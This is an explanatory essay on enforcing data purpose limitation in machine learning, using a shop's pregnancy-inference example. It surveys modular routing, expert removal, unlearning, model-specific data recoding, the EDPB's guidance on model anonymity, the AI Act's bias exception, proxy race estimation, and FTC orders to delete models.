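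They report results as a compute ratio, the share of its full training that an ordinary model needs to predict a subject as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means the tested model matches the fully trained ordinary model. With every document labelled, the modules came close to matching separately filtered models. With half the labels missing, the ratio for switched-off subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. In further tests on models of up to five billion parameters, performance on switched-off subjects fell further behind as the models grew, while the core continued to perform well.

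If routing also works on purchase histories, it could help a shop that knows about only a few pregnancies. In the earlier example, deleting the ten baby club members' records barely changed the forecasts because 40 other pregnant members remained in the data. Routing those ten records to a module might cause much of what the model learns from the other 40 to end up there too. But these studies tested absorption on text and a simple game, and pregnant members' purchases differ from other members' purchases much less than Spanish differs from English.

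Routed data can also influence the weights that stay on. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches from restricted subjects updated the core as well as the module, because this made the model better at those subjects. The core has therefore learned from restricted data even when the module is switched off. That may be acceptable if the aim is to withhold virology from the public, but it would not satisfy a customer who had objected to any use of her records.

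### A module for each data owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the parts further apart. Each data owner copies the feedforward layers of a public language model with seven billion parameters, then trains the copy on its own data while all the public weights stay frozen. The owner shares the trained copy, called an expert, but not the data. A router sends each token to the experts that suit it best. The experts work together without joint training because each was trained alongside the same frozen public model.

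The full system combines the public model with seven experts. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert made the system worse at writing news but hardly changed its other results.

Shi and colleagues say that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its data. This is true of the basic design, since no other weights have learned from that data. An optional step that tunes the router weakens the guarantee slightly. A classifier trained on an owner's data selects similar public documents, and tuning on these documents adjusts the router's settings for all the experts together. Those adjustments could leave a faint trace of the owner's data after its expert is removed.

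While an expert is in use, its data can leak. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many it could complete almost word for word. The public model, which had never seen the documents, completed 0.1% of them. The combined system completed 0.7%, and a model trained further on the mathematical data alone completed 1.6%. They recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data.

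The design suits a purpose that depends on where data came from. If the shop's pharmacy counter has its own expert, the shop can remove that expert when customers withdraw their consent. The design works less well for many scattered objections, because each affected expert would need retraining, like SISA's shards.

### What the remaining weights can rebuild

Removing an expert removes its data, but the model may have learned the same things from other data. The scores of Shi and colleagues' individual models give some idea of how much. Each of the three specialised models below is the public model further trained on one kind of data.

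| | Mathematics | Coding | Writing news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Trained further on mathematics | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Trained further on code | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 |
| Trained further on news | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| All eight parts combined | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

The model trained on mathematics scored 15.8 on coding, not far below the 21.0 of the model trained on code. If the owner of the code withdrew the code expert, the system could probably still write programs. The public model, whose training data excluded news articles, was already almost as good at writing news as the model trained on them. Removing the mathematics expert should matter more, because neither the public model nor the other two specialised models could do much mathematics.

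Roland and colleagues found the same thing with children's stories. They trained a filtered model without any stories about deadlines, yet its compute ratio on those stories was 0.65. The modular model's ratio was 0.61 with the deadline module off. Most of what a model needs to predict these stories is ordinary English, which it can learn from any story. Loss also falls slowly late in training, so a ratio of 0.61 means a fairly small difference in how well the model predicts the text.

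In a simpler case from Cloud and colleagues, a network trained only to compress and redraw images of the digits 0 to 4 could also redraw 5 to 9 with little error, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Routing separated the two abilities when both sets were available for training. It sent 0 to 4 to one half of the representation and 5 to 9 to the other, while training penalised large values in both. A decoder given only the second half produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

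The most useful test for proxies is Shilov and colleagues' attempt to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also contain biology, much as ordinary purchases can reveal pregnancy. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter removed the related subjects too. Routing left less biology in the model than either filter did, and the model predicted the related subjects better than one trained with the strict filter. Routing therefore separated some of the biology from useful articles that contained it, but it needed about 5% more computation to reach the same performance on general subjects.

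A model that had unlearned the knowledge through RMU, which scrambles internal representations, regained it after 13 million tokens of further training on biology. The routed and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million tokens, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. Some of the routed model's resistance may come from its slightly worse general performance. In the later stages of retraining, it resisted no better than a weakly filtered model whose original training Shilov and colleagues had stopped early to match its general performance.

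These studies measured what a model knows by how well it predicts text. None switched a module off and then tried to infer a hidden attribute of a person from correlated inputs. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable when a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt, and a purchase history supplies clues in the same way. Even if the core never learned what pregnancy is, marketing can train a probe on its representation as long as that representation distinguishes lotion buyers from other members. Stadler and colleagues' least-privilege theorem also applies to the part of the model left on.

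### Data that only one model can read

The shop could instead alter the data and leave the model unchanged. In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) recode data so that only one authorised model can read them. They describe this as a way to enforce purpose limitation after the data have left their owner's control.

The method relies on changes that the authorised model's first layer barely registers. Suppose that layer only adds two inputs together. An input of (3, 2) gives 5. Adding 10 to the first number and subtracting 10 from the second gives (13, −8), and the sum is still 5. A different model that reads the first number alone now gets 13 instead of 3. In a real network, the owner finds the directions that the first layer W nearly ignores and adds random noise d along them, so that

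W(x + d) ≈ Wx

Another model has different weights and is insensitive to different directions, so the noise disrupts it. Finding the directions took less than 0.2 seconds for each model tested, and recoding an image takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

On a standard set of photographs, the authorised ResNet-50 network classified 80.2% of recoded images correctly, compared with 80.3% of the originals. Four other networks classified at most 0.1% of the recoded images correctly. The method worked less well when SwinV2 was the authorised model. SwinV2's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 71.7%, and the other networks still classified between 4% and 13% of the images correctly. On a test of sentence similarity, an unauthorised text model still scored 63.5 on recoded text, compared with 87.5 on normal text.

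Wang and colleagues then let attackers retrain their models on recoded images with the correct labels. Accuracy stayed between 10% and 12%, about the level of guessing among ten classes. Yet any network with the authorised model's first layer could read the images normally. Wang and colleagues also accept that an attacker who estimates the directions of the noise could remove some of it.

A more basic problem for purpose limitation is that the method ties data to a model, and a model can serve several purposes. After the first layer, the authorised model computes almost the same numbers from recoded data as from the originals, so a probe that could detect pregnancy in its representations before still can. Suppose the shop sends recoded purchase histories to a supplier that runs the forecasting model. The supplier's own pregnancy detector would fail on them, but the supplier could attach a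 new final layer to the forecasting model to detect pregnancy, as Song and Shmatikov did with their own model. Wang and colleagues tested how well models performed their tasks, but not whether the authorised model still revealed protected attributes.

### Who sets the switch

All of these designs need something to decide which parts of the model a request may use. In *No More, No Less* an allocator decides, and in the experiments it had only the prompt and the model's uncertainty as inputs. The adaptive allocators granted more privilege when uncertainty was high, which saves computation on easy questions. The same rule would be perverse for controlling access, because if marketing asked which members were pregnant and the model's uncertainty was high, the allocator would let it use more of the network to answer.

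An allocator that enforces purposes has to know who is asking and why, which the prompt can't establish because the stock team and marketing can send identical text. The shop would have to use its existing accounts, roles and declared purposes. An analyst who falsely declares "stock management" would get the stock team's modules, just as the same false declaration would get her the purchase table. The switch therefore belongs to the policy layer, even though it acts on the weights. The same is true of Shi and colleagues' experts, because an owner who opts out depends on whoever runs the combined model to remove the expert.

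Acting on the weights still has advantages over filtering outputs. A filter has to recognise a forbidden answer each time, and a user can keep rephrasing the question until one gets through. Rephrasing doesn't help if the knowledge is confined to a module that is switched off. The owner can also delete the module before handing the model over, as Roland and colleagues suggest for models released to the public. The hospital that sells its voice model to an insurer could delete a psychiatric module so that it would not have to trust the insurer's declarations. It would still have to worry about retraining and about what the remaining model can infer from a voice.

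Routing also requires the shop to choose its divisions before training, since a module exists only for subjects that were labelled in advance. This fits the GDPR's requirement that an organisation specify its purposes at the start, but adding a restriction later may require retraining. Shi and colleagues' design is more flexible because an owner can add an expert at any time.

The shop's case is harder than any of these because the two teams want the same computation. Suppose routing moved everything that links lotion to nappies into one module. The shop would order too few nappies with the module off, but switching it on would make the forecasts rank lotion buyers first, which is the list that marketing wants. The stock team needs only the total, so the shop could switch the module on, add up the forecasts and release nothing about individual members. That would protect members from marketing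 through a rule about outputs rather than through the division of weights.

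## What can be proved to a regulator

A regulator who inspects the shop has a model file, some test reports and a manager's statement that the stock team releases only totals. From these, she has to decide whether to believe the engineers' claims about what they have erased, unlearned or switched off. The most detailed European guidance for that decision is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The Board adopted it on 17 December 2024, after the Irish authority asked how the GDPR applies to trained models.

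The Opinion covers when a model is anonymous, when a developer can rely on legitimate interest, and what follows if the training was unlawful. The Board left the compatibility test in Article 6(4) and the rules on special categories to national authorities. The Board expects developers to describe their purpose in some detail, including the type of model, its expected functions, and whether they will use it internally or sell it. But the Opinion gives inspectors no test for whether a model keeps to that purpose.

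### When a model counts as anonymous

According to the EDPB, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters after training, so regulators have to judge anonymity case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data trained it, there is an insignificant risk that somebody could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The regulator has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A model fine-tuned on recordings to mimic someone's voice cannot be anonymous, because it is designed to reproduce personal data.

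A regulator should decide how much testing to expect based on who can access the model. If anyone can download it, an unknown number of people may attack it with unknown methods, while only employees can attack an internal model. Output filters reduce the risk from queries but may do nothing against a person who has the weights.

This test protects only the people in the training data. The hospital's voice model could pass it and still detect depression in an insurance applicant who isn't in that data. A finding of anonymity therefore doesn't rule out that a model can infer protected information about new people, which is the hard case for purpose limitation.

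The legal standard may soon change. The Opinion refers regulators to guidance from 2014, which the Board plans to replace with its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If regulators apply this to models, the shop's forecaster might be personal data for the shop, which has the purchase histories, and anonymous for a supplier that doesn't have them.

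### Documents and tests

The developer has to prove that its model is anonymous. The EDPB lists evidence that a regulator may examine, though no single item is decisive. Some of it concerns design, such as how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out, and whether it trained with differential privacy. The regulator can also read code reviews and audits, the data protection officer's advice, the risk assessment, and the threat model, which sets out the attacks the developer prepared for.

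Test reports should state who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly. The Board names several attacks to try, including membership inference (working out whether someone's record was in the training data), attribute inference, and attempts to reconstruct the data. It warns that passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

If the documents don't allow the regulator to confirm that the developer took effective measures, she can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle without extracting anyone's data. This makes good records valuable. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission's review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025, has a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls.

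### If the training was unlawful

A regulator who finds that a company trained a model unlawfully can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the data concerned. If partial erasure is impossible, the EDPB says she may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that is proportionate. She can consider whether retraining would solve the problem. If the shop offered to retrain its forecaster without the thousand objectors' data, which would be fairly cheap, she would struggle to justify ordering the model's erasure.

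The consequences of unlawful training for later use depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does and the same company keeps using it, the unlawful training counts against the company when it relies on legitimate interest. A company that acquires such a model must check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the Board doesn't treat this declaration as conclusive.

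If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect later use. The regulator can still punish the training, and the GDPR still covers any new personal data that a user gives the model. Developers therefore have a reason to claim anonymity, because one whose model is anonymous can keep it despite having had no right to use the training data. The Board insists that a bare claim isn't enough, and slides from its secretariat add that "the bar is high" (EDPB, 2025).

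### The labels an auditor needs

Most of the technical evidence requires pregnancy labels for some members. These labels are health data, so the shop may not collect them unless an exception in Article 9 of the GDPR applies.

The AI Act contains one for detecting and correcting bias. Until July 2026 it applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. All of them must show that using the data is strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

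- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits restrict reuse of the data, with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures;
- only authorised people have access, under strict controls, and the organisation documents that access;
- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
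- its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

For the systems the article newly covers, the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require their providers and deployers to look for bias.

The digital rights group EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendment "weakens or complicates safeguards". In January, the EU's data protection bodies had asked for the exception to stay strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict standard and the old safeguards, but many more organisations can now use the exception.

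The exception fits purpose limitation poorly. An insurer could use it to test whether its prices discriminate against an ethnic group, but the shop wants to know whether marketing could pick out pregnant members, which is a privacy question. The forecasts might treat every member fairly and still reveal who is pregnant. A lawyer could argue that the resulting advertising discriminates, but the article doesn't mention audits of what a model can infer.

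Its conditions also make outside checks harder. If nobody else may access the labels, an independent auditor can't simply take a copy and repeat the shop's test. Once the shop has deleted the labels, it can't use them to refit an eraser after the next round of training. The first condition may rule out real labels where invented examples work, as they did when Karvonen and Marks edited hiring models. The conditions don't apply to sex or age, because Article 9 doesn't list them.

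### Estimating race from a name and an address

American lenders face a similar shortage of labels, since they rarely know an applicant's race. As Sharma notes, they often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), or with a version that adds the first name. The method starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts that share for the applicant's neighbourhood.

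Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a group, so the odds that the applicant belongs to it are 1.5 to 1. If group members are three times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among group members and among everyone else. It can also mislead when someone has taken a spouse's surname.

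Even estimates that are right on average can hide a proxy. Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 belong to the group:

| Names and addresses | Applicants | Group members | Estimate for each applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the group | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Others | 750 | 50 | 7% |

The average estimate is about 47% for true members and 13% for everyone else. Suppose a feature singles out 100 applicants regardless of their names and addresses, and 90 of them are members. The average estimate among these 100 is 0.9 × 47% + 0.1 × 13%, or about 43%. Sharma's threshold for a group of this size is 83% at B = 19, so the feature passes a test it should clearly fail.

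Sharma therefore suggests lowering the threshold to the value that a true proxy would be expected to reach, about 41% in this example. But if the feature comes from the address, the estimates already take it into account and may not be diluted at all. A neighbourhood that really is 43% group members would then fail, although it is far below the intended threshold.

Estimated labels can shrink a gap in outcomes in the same way. If the lender approves 50% of group members and 70% of others, regardless of name and address, the true gap is 20 points. An auditor who weights each decision by the estimated probabilities gets approval rates of about 61% and 67%, a gap of less than seven points. She can correct the error if she knows how accurate the estimates are, but to measure that accuracy she needs some applicants whose race she knows.

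The shop has no equivalent of the surname. It could estimate pregnancy only from purchases, which is the inference it is trying to prevent.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

A company could offer the regulator several kinds of evidence, and they answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at chance | This probe, with these labels, did not find Z in the representations | Another probe finds it, or a reader who knows the task's answer does |
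| Attribution report | How one method divides credit for the output among the inputs | A step inside the model works out Z from proxies |
| Certified removal | The procedure gives nearly the same model as retraining without the records | The model infers the same facts from other people's records |
| Signed statement of deletion | Somebody takes responsibility for saying that the files are gone | Copies remain elsewhere |
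| Access log | Which account used the model, when, and for what declared purpose | The declaration was false, or the permitted output reveals Z |

Purpose limitation is mainly a rule about use, and the access log is the only evidence directly about use, though it is the weakest evidence about what the model computes. A regulator who wants to know whether marketing ranked members by forecast should start with the log and interviews, because a probe can show that such a ranking would have worked but not whether anyone made one.

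Certified removal's guarantee describes a procedure, and the regulator can't confirm from the weights that the shop followed it. Suppose a model's only weight is the average spending of five members, each of whom spends €1. If one of them objects, the correct weight without their data is still €1. A shop that removed the data and one that ignored the request would have identical models, so the regulator needs evidence of how the shop produced the weight.

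Cryptography could supply some of the proof. The shop would publish a commitment, a short code that fixes its dataset and weights without revealing them. It would then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that a stated calculation on the committed data gave a stated result, without seeing the data. In principle, the shop could prove that its weights came from training on a dataset without the objectors, or that the gap between two groups on a committed test set is below a limit.

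Such a proof doesn't show that the test set is representative, that the labels are correct, or that marketing has no second model. Producing the proof also takes far more computation than the calculation it verifies. That may be acceptable for a linear forecaster, but it is a serious obstacle when the calculation is the training of a large network.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators can also act without knowing what a model computes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models because of the data used to build them, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. This requires only evidence that the company built the model with that data, so the regulator doesn't need a probe or labels for Z.

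The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz, the order covered any algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. In January 2021, a settlement with the photo app company Everalbum used similar wording for models developed with illegally collected user data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement that called the Everalbum case "an important course correction", because commissioners had earlier let violators keep such algorithms.

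The remedy then spread. When the FTC proposed that Amazon's camera company Ring delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, CyberScoop counted five cases in all, including one against a diet app for children. The proposed order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid (quoted in Mintz 2024) covered models derived from photos and videos that the chain had used in its facial recognition system. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how other enforcers and private litigants took up the remedy, and how it grew beyond unlawfully collected data.

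These orders go further than the EDPB's Opinion in one respect, because the words "in whole or in part" cover even a model that retains no personal data. In Europe, a developer could lawfully keep using a model once it was anonymous. Such an order would also cover the entire model even if the shop had trained it on a million lawful histories and only a thousand unlawful ones.

A case from 2026 shows how uncertain the remedy has become. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, with no contractual limit on their use. The FTC alleged that this broke OkCupid's own privacy policy. The March settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting, among other things, the purposes for which they use personal data. It imposes no fine and doesn't directly address the data Clarifai received, according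 to PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition* (2026).

Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified on 7 April that it had deleted the OKCupid data, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Clarifai later told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. The public therefore has little means of checking either claim.

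The FTC may order companies to delete data and algorithms less often in future. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March that these remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures". The agency can also undo past orders. In December 2025 it cited the president's AI Action Plan when it set aside a 2024 order against the AI writing assistant Rytr (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). That order banned a service, whereas an order to delete a model would be harder to reverse once the company had complied.

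### Prevention and punishment

The strongest argument for technical enforcement is that penalties can come years after the harm. OkCupid handed over the photos in 2014, a newspaper revealed it in 2019, and the settlement came in 2026. If the shop sends a pregnancy leaflet to a household where nobody else knew, a fine two years later doesn't make the pregnancy secret again. Deleting the module, or averaging the forecast over pregnancy, protects members even if marketing ignores the rules and no regulator ever inspects the shop.

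But an engineer has to know in advance which attributes to protect. The shop might remove pregnancy from its representations and then find marketing searching for members who are getting divorced or drinking heavily. Erasing each of those attributes too would require more labels and further reduce accuracy. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule already covers all of them. A regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the regulation's basic principles, without first identifying how the model represents divorce.

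An eraser also doesn't help with some kinds of misuse. Clarifai wanted the OkCupid photos to train facial recognition, so removing the information that identifies a face would have made them useless for the task. The problem was that OkCupid had no right to share them. A contract, a refusal or an access control could have stopped the transfer in 2014. Afterwards, the available remedies were to delete the photos and the models trained on them.

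Sanctions depend on someone discovering the misuse, and technical controls can help with that even when they can't prevent it. If the stock system releases only totals, marketing has to request individual forecasts another way. That request is logged, and a regulator can read the log without needing labels that show which customers are pregnant.
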